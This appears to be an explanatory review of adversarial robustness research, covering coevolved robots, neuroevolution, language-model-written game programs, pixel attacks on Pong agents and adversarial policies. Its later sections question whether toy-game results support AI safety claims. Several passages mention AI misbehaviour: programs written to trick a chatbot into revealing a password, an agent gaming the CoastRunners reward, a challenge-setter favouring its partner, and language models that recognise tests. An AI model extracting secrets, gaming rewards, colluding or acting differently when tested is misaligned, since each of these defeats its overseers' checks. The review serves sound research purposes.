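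A chase ends when the predator touches the prey, or after 500 cycles of sensing and moving, which take about 35 seconds. The prey's score is the fraction of the 500 cycles that it survives, and the predator's score is the remaining fraction. If the predator makes contact after 150 cycles, the prey scores 0.3 and the predator 0.7. Neither robot scores points for its distance from the other or its driving style.

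*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes the tactics that appeared in one of ten simulated runs, each with 80 predators and 80 prey. At first, most robots just turned on the spot. Then the prey began to drive fast, and the predators learned to track them and cut them off. The predators became so good at this that they nearly always caught the prey before hitting a wall, so they lost the ability to avoid walls.

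The prey then switched to waiting for the predators and backing away when they came near. This failed when predators approached from a side without sensors. Later the prey went back to racing along the walls, and the predators responded with a "spider" strategy of backing against a wall and waiting for the prey, which could not detect them in time to stop. Finally, the prey spun quickly on the spot, which made them harder to approach from a blind side, and backed away as soon as they detected a predator.

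In a separate set of simulations, Floreano and colleagues calculated a second score based on distance, without using it for selection, to see whether the robots followed the obvious strategies. The prey tended to maximize their distance from the predator, but the predators tended to wait for the right moment to attack instead of trying to minimize that distance. Rewarding predators for staying close would have discouraged this tactic.

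None of the tactics lasted. *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, by Floreano and Nolfi, describes a similar simulation in which the best predators of about generation 90 could hardly catch the best prey of several much earlier periods. The variety of tactics alone therefore does not show that the robots became more robust.

Floreano and colleagues cite an experiment in which predators evolved against a single fixed prey, taken from an earlier coevolution run. These predators did not become as good as predators that coevolved with their prey. The arms-race argument predicts this result, although the experiment took place in a different environment from the one described here.

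Floreano and colleagues also tried to see how competition eliminates fragile controllers. They took the 22 numbers in the prey's network, fixed their sizes and tried every combination of signs, which gives 2²² = 4,194,304 prey. Each one faced the best predators of the first eight generations and of generation 20, in almost 40 million simulated chases. The prey's scores generally fell as the early predators evolved. Some groups of similar prey stayed better than the rest against successive predators, while others lost their advantage. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the groups that lost their advantage are brittle solutions, which competition would eliminate. The evidence is indirect, since all the predators came from one run and every chase began from the same position.

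Unpredictable opponents may also favor general strategies. Floreano and Nolfi let evolution choose how much random noise to add to each connection in a network. In five of six runs, the prey evolved noisier networks than the predators, and their movements became hard to predict. The advantage mostly stopped swinging back and forth between the two sides. Floreano and Nolfi's explanation is that a tactic tuned to one opponent's habits is useless against an opponent with no fixed habits, so only fairly general tactics work. However, the two sides took about 20 generations to become evenly matched instead of ten, and the predators moved less precisely.

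In another six runs, the networks adjusted their own weights during each chase. This helped mainly the predators, which outscored the prey in most generations. To check that the prey had not just become worse, Floreano and Nolfi tested the predators from one run against prey that had evolved with fixed weights, and the predators still had the advantage.

Floreano and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on physical robots, with 20 predators and 20 prey. The 25 generations took about 40 hours. By generation 20, the prey was spinning in place and dodging, and the predator was circling back after each miss to attack again. The physical robots used only some of the tactics seen in simulation. Floreano and colleagues attribute this to the much greater noise in the real world, which eliminated brittle tactics that had survived in the simulator.

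### The robot duel

Stanley and Miikkulainen argue that fixed-size networks are poorly suited to an arms race. Once a network has found a good strategy, evolution can add a new skill only by changing weights that the old skill depends on. Their method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), lets networks grow instead.

Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs. A mutation can add a connection or insert a new unit into an existing connection. The connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1, and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behavior changes only slightly at first. Later mutations can change what the new unit does. Added structure usually makes a network worse before it makes it better, so NEAT gives new structures time to improve by grouping similar networks into species and having networks compete mainly within their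 own species.

To test the method, Stanley and Miikkulainen created a duel between two simulated robots in a room with food. Moving uses energy and eating restores it. When the robots collide, the one with more energy wins, so winning depends on when a robot chases, flees and eats. Each robot has five sensors for food, five for its opponent, one for walls and one for the difference in energy. Three outputs control turning left, turning right and moving forward. A constant input brings the number of inputs to 13, so the starting network has 13 × 3 = 39 connections.

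Each of the two populations had 256 networks. In each generation, every network played 12 opponents twice, once from each side of the room. Four opponents were the champions of the other population's best species, and eight came at random from a hall of fame. A network scored one point for a win and none for a loss or a game with no winner after 750 steps.

No perfect player exists for this game to measure progress against, so Stanley and Miikkulainen compared networks with each other. Two networks played 288 games, using 144 arrangements of food from both starting sides, and the one that won more games was counted as superior. They then used these comparisons to build a ranking called a *dominance tournament*. The first generation's champion enters automatically, and a later champion enters only if it is superior to every network already in the ranking.

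For example, if a new champion beats the first, second and fourth networks in the ranking but loses to the third, it does not enter. This rule prevents circles within the ranking by leaving out the champions that would create them. A long ranking shows that a sequence of ever stronger networks appeared during the run, but not that every generation improved on the last. The 13 runs with growing networks produced an average of 15 ranked networks over 500 generations. On average, a network won about 50 more of the 288 games than the one ranked just below it.

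To compare growing networks with other kinds, Stanley and Miikkulainen measured how far up the growing networks' rankings each run's best network could get. A network that beat the first 13 of 15 ranked opponents scored 13/15, or 86.7 percent. The last column of the table gives the average generation at which growing networks reached the same level.

| Type of network | Runs | Average score | Equivalent generation of growing networks |
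|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 13 | 91.4% | 343 |
| Fixed, 10 hidden units, 263 connections | 3 | 40.4% | 24 |
| Fixed, 5 hidden units, 144 connections | 7 | 80.3% | 159 |
| Fixed, same layout as the best grown network | 5 | 82.4% | 193 |
| Shrinking, from 12 hidden units and 339 connections | 5 | 57.3% | 56 |

The best grown network had 11 hidden units and 202 connections. Starting evolution with this layout worked less well than letting the network grow into it, so the advantage came partly from the order in which evolution solved the problem. Growth mattered much less than the 40.4 percent figure suggests, since small fixed networks reached about 80 percent. However, Stanley and Miikkulainen found the right size only after considerable experimentation. The comparison may somewhat favor growing networks, because all the ranked opponents were growing networks too.

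One run shows how a network can add new structure and keep its old skills. At generation 100, the best network of one species followed its opponent even when the opponent had more energy and was therefore dangerous. By generation 200, through changes to existing weights alone, it had learned to rest when it was low on energy while its opponent wasted energy moving around. At generation 267, a new hidden unit allowed it to switch suddenly to an all-out attack, and it still rested when it was at a disadvantage. By generation 315, another new unit had improved the timing of its attacks.

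NEAT adds structure but never removes it, so the networks might have grown even if growth didn't help them play. To check this, Stanley and Miikkulainen ran five evolutions with the winner of each game picked at random. Those populations contained both very small and very large networks throughout. But in the real runs, the ranked networks grew steadily from no hidden units to an average of almost six, which suggests that larger networks played better.

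All of this is evidence of stronger play against other evolved networks. Stanley and Miikkulainen did not train a new opponent specifically to beat a finished champion, so the experiment did not measure how exploitable the champions were.

### Foundation Model Self-Play

The robots in the previous two experiments are neural networks, but the players in two more recent experiments are computer programs, as Reynolds's tag players were. A language model, itself a very large neural network, writes the programs but does not play.

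Dharna and colleagues turned to language models because ordinary self-play often gets stuck. Small changes to a strategy may all make it worse even when a completely different strategy would be much better. A language model can jump from one approach to another, for instance from running in circles to predicting the pursuer's path.

They tested this in Car Tag, the version of the homicidal chauffeur introduced earlier. The evader scores the fraction of the 1,000 steps it survives and the pursuer scores the rest, so a catch at step 640 gives the evader 0.64 and the pursuer 0.36. Each pair of programs played 100 games from random starting positions. The first pursuer always steered toward the evader's current position, and the first evader turned in a random direction every 20 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote new Python programs until each side had 250.

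Dharna and colleagues compared four ways of doing this:

- *Vanilla* self-play keeps one program per side. The model sees the two current programs and their score, and tries to improve one of them.
- *Novelty-search* self-play keeps every program that is different enough from those already in an archive, however badly it plays.
- *Quality-diversity* self-play also keeps programs that are different. If a new program resembles an old one, only the better of the two stays.
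- The *open-loop* version is the control. The model sees an earlier program and writes a new one, but receives no scores.

All four methods produced pursuers that were at least as good as the human-written ones. The best of these pursuers searched through possible future moves before choosing a direction. Good evaders were simpler programs, but only vanilla and quality-diversity self-play produced any that matched Turn90, a strong human-written program. The vanilla version's best evader had the highest rating of all, although most of its other evaders were poor. Quality-diversity self-play was the only method that consistently did well on both sides, but the differences between the methods' best programs were not statistically significant.

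We can infer little from these results about whether competition made the programs better, because the open-loop version produced excellent pursuers without any information about the contest. Dharna and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had already learned good control strategies from textbooks and public code. In a second, less familiar game, the programs had to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. The versions with feedback found ways past the first six of seven levels of defense, while the open-loop version reliably beat only the first two. However, the defenses were fixed, so the test shows the value of feedback rather than of an arms race.

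### Digital Red Queen

A better test of the argument is a game that the language model does not already play well. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a programming game from 1984. Its players are again programs rather than neural networks, and it does not involve a chase. The programs, called warriors, share 8,000 cells of memory, and each tries to make the others crash while it keeps running. Because the memory holds both code and data, a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions or its own. Warriors that the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote without any evolution beat only 1.7 percent of human-written warriors on average.

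The method's name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running just to stay in the same place. Each round produces one new warrior:

1. Start with all the earlier winners, and ask the language model to modify them.
2. Run each new version in battles that include every earlier winner.
3. Keep the best version of each behavioral type, defined by how much memory it uses and how many processes it starts.
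4. Repeat many times, then add the best warrior to the list of winners.

The earlier winners never change. The model does not receive the results of the battles, so competition affects the outcome only by determining which versions are kept. The scoring rewards both survival and attack. A battle between two warriors is worth 2 points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors alive at each moment split that moment's points equally. If both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. A warrior that eliminates its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points, 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second.

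Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against a fixed opponent, with a separate run for each of 294 human-written warriors. At least one evolved warrior could beat or tie each of 96.3 percent of the human-written ones. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 percent on average, as each had learned to exploit one opponent.

They then ran the full method 96 times, starting from a different human-written warrior each time. To measure general robustness, they tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors not used in training and counted the share that each winner beat or tied. On average, this share rose over the rounds, even when each new warrior faced only the previous round's winner. A single opponent that keeps changing can therefore be enough to push players toward more general strategies. When new warriors faced up to ten earlier winners instead of one, there were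 77 percent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

This supports the arms-race argument more directly than Car Tag does, because the model started so weak and the test opponents played no part in the evolution. Some of the improvement may still come from the amount of searching rather than from the changing opponents, since each round builds on all the earlier ones.

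Across the 96 runs, the warriors also developed increasingly similar strengths and weaknesses, while their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behavior by its scores against all 317 human-written opponents, and found that these scores grew more similar across runs. They compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The effect was weak and did not appear in every run. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

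The convergence suggests that the winners were moving toward a generally good way of playing, not just adapting to their particular rivals. But a generally good player can still have reliable weaknesses. One of the best warriors beat 254 of 317 human-written programs (80.13 percent), tied 14 and lost to 49. Someone who wanted to defeat it could use one of those 49 programs instead of training an attacker.

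## The case that only a dedicated attacker measures robustness

A win rate measures how well a controller does against the opponents it has already faced. A controller that wins nearly 100 percent of its games might still lose every time to some other opponent, perhaps one that is a much weaker player overall. Some researchers therefore argue that the only real test of robustness is to freeze the finished controller and train an opponent solely to beat it.

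Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, makes this case from experiments with simulated robots. The robots' controllers did well on average against ordinary and random opponents, but extremely badly against opponents trained to beat them. These failures would have been hard to find by hand, because the winning opponents did not look dangerous. He recommends testing safety-critical controllers by attacking them.

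The test lets the attacker try again and again while the victim learns nothing. Developers of safety-critical systems usually create the same conditions, because they validate a controller and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Anyone who meets such a system repeatedly has the attacker's advantage. The test may still seem unfair, and Gleave admitted some sympathy for the victims in an interview on Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast. He said that if someone could wipe his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a way to make him blunder reliably.

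### Attacks on what a Pong agent sees

The earliest attacks on trained game-playing networks changed their input. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used three reinforcement learning methods to train networks to play Pong and three other Atari games. Each network took as input the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which gave 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1.

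Their attack, the *fast gradient sign method*, came from research on image recognition. It adds a change η to the input:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the input, θ is the network's weights, and *y* is the set of probabilities the network gives to the possible actions. *J* measures how far *y* is from giving all the probability to the most probable action, so raising *J* makes that action less likely. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower *J*. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises *J*. Training a network uses a similar calculation to change the weights instead of the pixels.

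A tiny controller might take four pixels as input. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds the results, then moves up if the total is positive and down if it is negative. The attacker may change each brightness by 0.1.

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Change | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | +3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
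| 4 | −2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The original total is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the controller moves down. The attack adds 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, bringing the total to +0.4, so the controller moves up. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 would have added only 0.2, because the pixels' effects partly cancel.

With more pixels, the attacker can make each change much smaller. Suppose a controller computes a weighted sum of 28,224 inputs, and every weight is 0.01 in size. Changing each input by 0.001 in the worst direction shifts the sum by 0.28. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.0017, 168 times smaller. Real networks are more complex, but they often behave almost like a weighted sum when the changes are small.

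Huang and colleagues found that attacks with ε = 0.001 often cut a network's score by half or more. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so rounding would erase such a small change and leave the saved screen identical to the original. An attacker therefore has to make the change after the computer has converted the image into the network's inputs.

The attacker could also concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. With ε = 0.001, it could turn about 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white. On Pong, the most damaging change drew a fake ball below the real one, and the network missed the real ball and lost the point. A person would see such changes, but they usually reduced scores even more than the invisible ones.

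All three training methods produced vulnerable networks. Deep Q-networks, which estimate the future score for each action and pick the action with the highest estimate, were the most vulnerable to the invisible change on Pong. An attacker without the victim's weights could train its own network on the same game, work out the changes that would fool that network, and use them on the victim. This worked less well, but it still lowered scores significantly in most games.

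*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found the gradient method orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on Pong, as the calculation above would suggest. A network that plays well on a noisy screen may therefore still be very easy to attack. The attacker could also save effort by changing the screen only when the network's own estimate of its prospects indicated that a mistake would badly hurt its play.

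### Later observation attacks

The gradient method is still in use. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, includes it and a stronger version that takes several gradient steps instead of one. But researchers now also train networks to choose the changes, because the change that does the most immediate harm may not be the one that makes the victim lose the most points in the end.

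In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that accounts for its own earlier changes, so that the victim's errors build on one another. In tests that included Atari games, it did about 3 percent better than earlier attackers trained on the victim's score.

Recent theory helps explain why good players are so easy to fool. Faintly altering a Pong screen doesn't change the best move, so a perfect player should still choose it. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, apart from rare exceptional situations, the best player of the normal game is also the most robust to observation attacks. They blame the usual training methods, which make a network's average error small. Robustness requires making its largest error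 small, because an attacker will look for the inputs where the error is largest.

An attacker also has to be tuned to the controller it targets. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied small networks, with two layers of 64 units, that controlled simulated walking and running robots. Each was trained with a method designed to resist observation attacks. Andam and colleagues tried 432 settings of one attack against six of these methods, and the best settings against one method were mostly different from the best settings against another. A tester who reuses an attacker that worked well against one controller may therefore overestimate the robustness of the next.

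The main comparison used 2,328 attackers per controller, compared with about 30 to 200 in earlier studies. The results for a simulated two-legged walker show why the number and variety of attackers matter. One controller scored 5,781 without an attack, 4,701 against the strongest attacker of one type, and 1,624 against an attacker of another type. If it had been tested only against the first type, it would have looked fairly robust.

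Normal performance was a poor guide to performance under attack. Of six controllers for a running robot, the one with the highest normal score, 5,666, fell to −89 against its strongest attacker, while the one with the lowest, 4,054, still scored 4,028. Averages over many attackers can also hide a few catastrophic failures. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result, or the average over the worst few percent.

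Testing this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. The six methods used about 8,300 hours of processor time for each type of robot, not counting the work of choosing the training settings.

### Training an opponent against one victim

To change what another player sees in an online game, an attacker would have to break into the server. Gleave and colleagues asked whether an opponent could do similar damage through legal moves alone. Their method in *Adversarial Policies* has four steps:

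1. Take a trained victim and freeze its weights.
2. Treat the victim as part of the environment.
3. Start an attacker with random weights and reward it only for the result: positive for a win, negative for a loss or a tie.
4. Train the attacker with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, then measure how often it wins.

In symbols, the second step replaces the rules of the game, *T*, with new rules that have the victim built in:

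$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

In each situation *s*, the attacker chooses an action *a*_α, the frozen victim π_ν chooses *a*_ν, and the game advances. The attacker has no access to the victim's weights. Because it gets no reward for blocking, kicking or even standing up, it can find any way of winning.

The victims came from OpenAI, where researchers had trained them by self-play against random older versions of their opponents. They controlled simulated robots in four games:

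- In *Kick and Defend*, a kicker takes a penalty shot against a goalkeeper.
- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoid robots each try to stay standing until the other has fallen.
- *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots.

The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

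In You Shall Not Pass, the victim is a runner. Its usual opponent stopped it in 47 percent of games, and the attacker stopped it in 86 percent. The attacker fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker in Kick and Defend also won from the ground, without trying to block the ball.

A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker could not use this trick in Sumo Humans. It learned instead to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games as it tried to tackle the kneeling robot. The attacker won 62 and 45 percent of games against the other two victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did, so training against a fixed victim does not always find a better strategy than normal play.

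The starting point of the search also matters. In the interview with Filan, Gleave described starting the attack from one of the victims' usual opponents instead of a network with random weights. That opponent already won many of its games, but it did not improve. The search got stuck, as ordinary self-play often does.

Fine-tuning a victim against its attacker protected it from that attacker, but a newly trained one beat it again.

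### Blinding the victim

To test whether the attacker was simply getting in the runner's way, Gleave and colleagues replaced the part of the victim's input that described its opponent with fixed, typical values, so the victim could no longer see what the opponent was doing. They changed nothing else. The table gives the percentage of You Shall Not Pass games the victim lost.

| | Usual opponent | Attacker |
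|---|---|---|
| Victim sees its opponent | 47 | 86 |
| Victim is blinded | 78 | 1 |

Blinding the victim made it much worse against its usual opponent but almost completely stopped the attacker, so the attacker must have been winning by changing what the victim saw. In this respect, the attack resembles the changes to Pong screens.

The result is odd because, in decision theory, extra information can never make an ideal player worse off, since the player can ignore it. These victims had learned to react to their opponents and could not stop reacting when it hurt them. Gleave's best guess, which nobody has confirmed, is that they relied on cues that are useful against normal opponents, such as which way a goalkeeper is leaning. An attacker might exaggerate such a cue and provoke a response strong enough to make the victim lose its balance.

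### Is the victim only reacting to strange play?

One objection is that any strange opponent might have beaten the victims, because they had never seen a goalkeeper writhing on the ground and any network may fail on inputs far from those it trained on.

Gleave and colleagues tested this objection with two other strange opponents, one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. These opponents won less than 1 percent of the time in You Shall Not Pass and both sumo games, so strangeness alone clearly was not enough to win there. They won 30 to 50 percent of the time in Kick and Defend. The objection has more force in that game because a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, even if the goalkeeper does nothing.

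They also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and measured how unusual it was compared with a normal game. The attackers caused the most unusual activity, but the activity caused by random opponents was almost as unusual. Both took the victims far outside their normal experience, but only the attackers regularly won. Gleave added in the interview that one of the victims had coped well when OpenAI's researchers pushed it with random forces.

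The objection is correct that the victims were outside their training distribution, but this does not explain why they lost. Even if it did, it would be a weak defense, because a real opponent may not behave like the ones in training.

A random opponent is a useful control in any such experiment. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes an earlier attack that took over one member of a team of cooperating agents, because making one member act at random could also raise the team's failure rate severely. Without that comparison, the experimenter can't tell whether the team failed because of the attacker's strategy or because it lost a member.

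### How much the opponent can show the victim

If an attacker wins by controlling part of what the victim sees, it should do better when that part is larger. The sumo games fit this idea. Attackers won far less often in Sumo Ants, where the victim sees 15 numbers describing the positions of its opponent's joints, than in Sumo Humans, where it sees 24.

Gleave pointed out in the interview that this comparison is flawed because a four-legged robot with a low center of gravity is hard to knock over or confuse into falling, whatever it sees. Filan suggested letting an ant attack a humanoid, which would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI had not trained any victims for that contest.

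*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) offers a cleaner test using Simple Push, a game on a flat plane with two landmarks. A defender knows which landmark is the real target and tries to stay near it, while an aggressor tries to get closer to it than the defender. The original attack failed in this game. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 meaningless signals. The signals did not affect movement or scoring, but they let the attacker control more of the victim's input, and the attack then worked. It was strong only when the attacker played as the defender, perhaps because an aggressor has to watch its opponent to work out which landmark is real.

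They also found successful attackers in Laser Tag, a simple game on a grid, although some victims were hard to beat. So a large input helps the attacker but is not always necessary.

In a basic chase, the pursuer observes little more than the evader's position, so the evader has few ways to confuse it. Gleave expected such attacks to be difficult when each player is only a moving point. The pursuer could still be highly exploitable in the ordinary sense if it handles some positions badly and the evader learns to reach them.

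### An attack on two-player Pong

*Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) applied the frozen-victim method to Roboschool Pong, in which two learned players control the paddles. The victim, trained by self-play, received 13 numbers as input instead of screen images, and four of those numbers described the attacker.

They argued that the original attack used a general training method that was not designed to find weaknesses. Their version adds a second goal to winning:

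$$L_{ad} = \lVert \hat{a}_\nu - a_\nu \rVert - \lVert \hat{o}_\nu - o_\nu \rVert$$

Here *o*_ν and *a*_ν are what the victim would normally see and do next, and the symbols with hats are what it sees and does after the attacker changes its own move. As in a pixel attack, the attacker gains by changing the victim's action a lot while changing what the victim sees only a little. It does this using legal moves, as an adversarial policy does.

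The attacker cannot read the victim's network, so it trains one network to imitate the victim and another to predict what the victim will see next. It also estimates how much the victim's choice depends on the attacker at each moment, and gives the second goal more weight when the choice depends on it strongly. Wu and colleagues compared their attack with the original in Pong and in You Shall Not Pass.

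| | Original attack | Wu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: games won by the attacker | 90% | 100% |
| Pong: training needed to win half the games | 1.3 million iterations | 1.0 million iterations |
| You Shall Not Pass: games won by the attacker | about 50% | about 60% |
| You Shall Not Pass: training needed to win half the games | 20 million iterations | 11 million iterations |

The new attack is stronger, but the more important result for Pong may be that the original attack already won 90 percent of games. A self-trained Pong player that looks competent against its usual opponent can lose almost every game to an opponent trained to beat it, even though that opponent controls only four of the player's inputs.

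The experiments do not show how the attacker won at Pong, because none of them blinded the victim or replaced the attacker with a random player. The attacker may have confused the victim, learned to hit the ball where the victim was weak, or become a better player in general. The explanation does not matter for measuring exploitability, since a loss to any legal opponent counts. But the Pong result is not evidence for the strange, confusing behavior seen in the robot games.

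The figures for You Shall Not Pass also differ from those of Gleave and colleagues, whose attacker won 86 percent of games. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the random starting conditions of training. Part of it probably arises because they averaged eight training runs, whereas Gleave and colleagues reported the best attacker from five. The best attacker gives the tighter lower bound on the victim's exploitability, while the average shows how likely a single attempt is to find a weakness.

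### Taking away the victim's moves

An attacker could also remove some of the victim's legal actions before it chooses, as when a robot's motor fails or an online service stops accepting a command. Kujur (2026) studied such attackers in *When Actions Disappear*. They change the game to do as much harm as possible, but this doesn't test exploitability because it requires control over the environment.

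One of the test games is a chase on a 5-by-5 grid, in which prey tries to reach a goal before a predator intercepts it. Each player can move in four directions or stay put, and rewards run from −1 to +1. Without interference, the prey averaged +0.70. Always removing "up" made no real difference, because the prey found another route. Removing each action at random 30 percent of the time reduced the average to +0.04. An attacker trained to choose which action to remove in each position reduced it to −0.58.

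Most of the experiments used poker. Leduc poker normally has six cards, and Kujur made larger versions by adding more ranks. The victim was a deep Q-network, and the table shows its average result per hand.

| Distinct situations for the victim | No removal | Random removal | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
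| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Kujur divides the last column by the one before it and finds that the trained attacker's advantage grows from 2.2 times in the smallest game to 4.8 times in the largest. Almost all of the growth is between the first two rows, where random removal became about half as harmful. From 389 situations upward, the ratio hardly changes. If we subtract the losses that occur without removal, the ratios from the smallest game to the largest are 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4. Random testing clearly underestimates the damage in all four games, but the evidence that the gap keeps growing with size is weak.

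The trained attacker did more damage than random removal even when both affected the same number of situations. In the standard game, where Kujur matched them at about 65, the victim lost 1.03 a hand under random removal and 2.32 under the trained attacker. The attacker in the main experiments could see the victim's private card. It was weaker when it couldn't, but it still did considerably more damage than random removal.

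These victims and their opponents kept learning while the attacker removed some of the victims' actions. In a separate experiment with a simpler learning method, the victim averaged +0.05 a hand without interference. The average fell to −0.58 when the removals applied only during the final test, and to −2.65 when training continued under them. Further training probably made the results worse in part because the opponent was also learning and could exploit the moves the victim was now forced to make. The damage to a finished controller that suddenly loses some of its actions is therefore closer to the drop to −0.58.

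## The case against drawing safety conclusions from toy games

Skeptics of toy games can accept every result described so far and still object to using those results to make safety claims outside the games. Passing a test is evidence that a system is safe only if it predicts safe behavior where people will use the system. No experiment described so far shows this for Pong or pursuit-evasion games, and these games differ from real use in ways that make it doubtful.

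### What passing a test has to predict

AI researchers now borrow the vocabulary psychologists use for measuring things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines *construct validity* as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing the test should measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates several narrower questions. *Content validity* is about whether the test covers all the relevant cases, *predictive validity* is about whether its scores predict later outcomes, and *external validity* is about whether the result holds in other settings.

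Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. An AI system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably solve textbook linear algebra problems too, but concluding that it reasons as well as a human expert is a much bigger step.

Suppose developers try two tests on 100 systems and then watch the systems in use, where 50 behave safely and 50 do not.

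| | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Share of passing systems that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 82% |
| Test B | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50% |

A test can be perfectly repeatable and still provide no evidence of safety, if unsafe systems pass it as often as safe ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point about AI benchmarks, which can keep producing the same score while missing much of what they should measure. So skeptics can accept that small games are precise, which is their main attraction as experiments, and still doubt that the results are evidence of safety.

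To fill in this table for Pong, researchers would have to record how the tested systems behaved once in use. They could not do this for claims about other kinds of AI, such as language models, because those systems were not tested on Pong. A Pong result is evidence about a language model only if something the two systems share, such as a training method, explains the result.

It is also unclear whether robustness is a single trait that a test could measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a benchmark of whether language models refuse harmful requests, and found that no single trait accounted for the models' responses. The same may be true of robustness, since a controller can cope with altered pixels and still lose to a trained opponent.

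Getting the same result in several toy games would not do much to support a safety conclusion. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with similar formats sometimes correlate more strongly than those meant to measure the same concept. Results from Pong and a pursuit-evasion game might likewise agree only because both are simulated two-player games.

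### How toy games differ from real use

In Pong, designers can reward a controller for exactly what they want it to do, which is win points. In other tasks, they often have to reward a stand-in for what they want. This can go wrong even in a game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, retells how an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers rewarded it for its score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and averaged 20 percent more points than human players. Pong leaves little room for this kind of failure, so a method that produces a good Pong player may still fail this way in other tasks.

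A known score also makes exploitability well defined, because the value of the game and the best response both depend on an agreed payoff, which an assistant answering someone's email does not have.

The controller in these games faces a single opponent, visible or at least known to exist, whose goal is the exact opposite of its own. Real systems deal with many people, most of them harmless and a few of them hiding their intentions. With more than two parties, some can also collude, which is impossible between two players whose interests are completely opposed. Dharna and colleagues describe a training method called PAIRED, in which one system sets challenges for two others and gets a higher reward when a chosen partner outscores the other. When researchers tried it on a simulated robot, the challenge-setter apparently learned to tell the two apart. It made the task easy for its partner and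 applied much stronger forces to the other, which learned little.

Toy games also have few inputs and actions. Atari Pong has six actions, and the evolved predator robot had 13 sensor readings. A language model that picks each fragment of text from a list of 50,000 can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different passages of 100 fragments. Testers can try almost none of these, so they could miss a dangerous one. This difference weakens the evidence from good results in small games more than the evidence from bad ones, because a network that resists attack with 13 inputs may be vulnerable with thousands. Extra inputs can make an attack possible. In Simple Push, the attack succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for meaningless signals.

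Many of the dangers that worry safety researchers require language, tools or memory. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, list eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control:

- agency, which includes planning and using tools
- autonomous replication
- goal misgeneralization, or pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training
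- persuasion
- reward hacking, or exploiting a badly designed reward
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, or knowledge of itself and its circumstances
- strategic deception

A Pong network could plausibly show only two safety failures, goal misgeneralization and reward hacking. It cannot use language to persuade anyone or tools to copy itself, and it often has no memory beyond the last few frames.

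### Systems that can recognize a test

A Pong network computes the same probabilities from the same screen whether or not anyone is testing it. This is convenient for experimenters, but they can no longer assume that a language model behaves the same way in a test as outside one.

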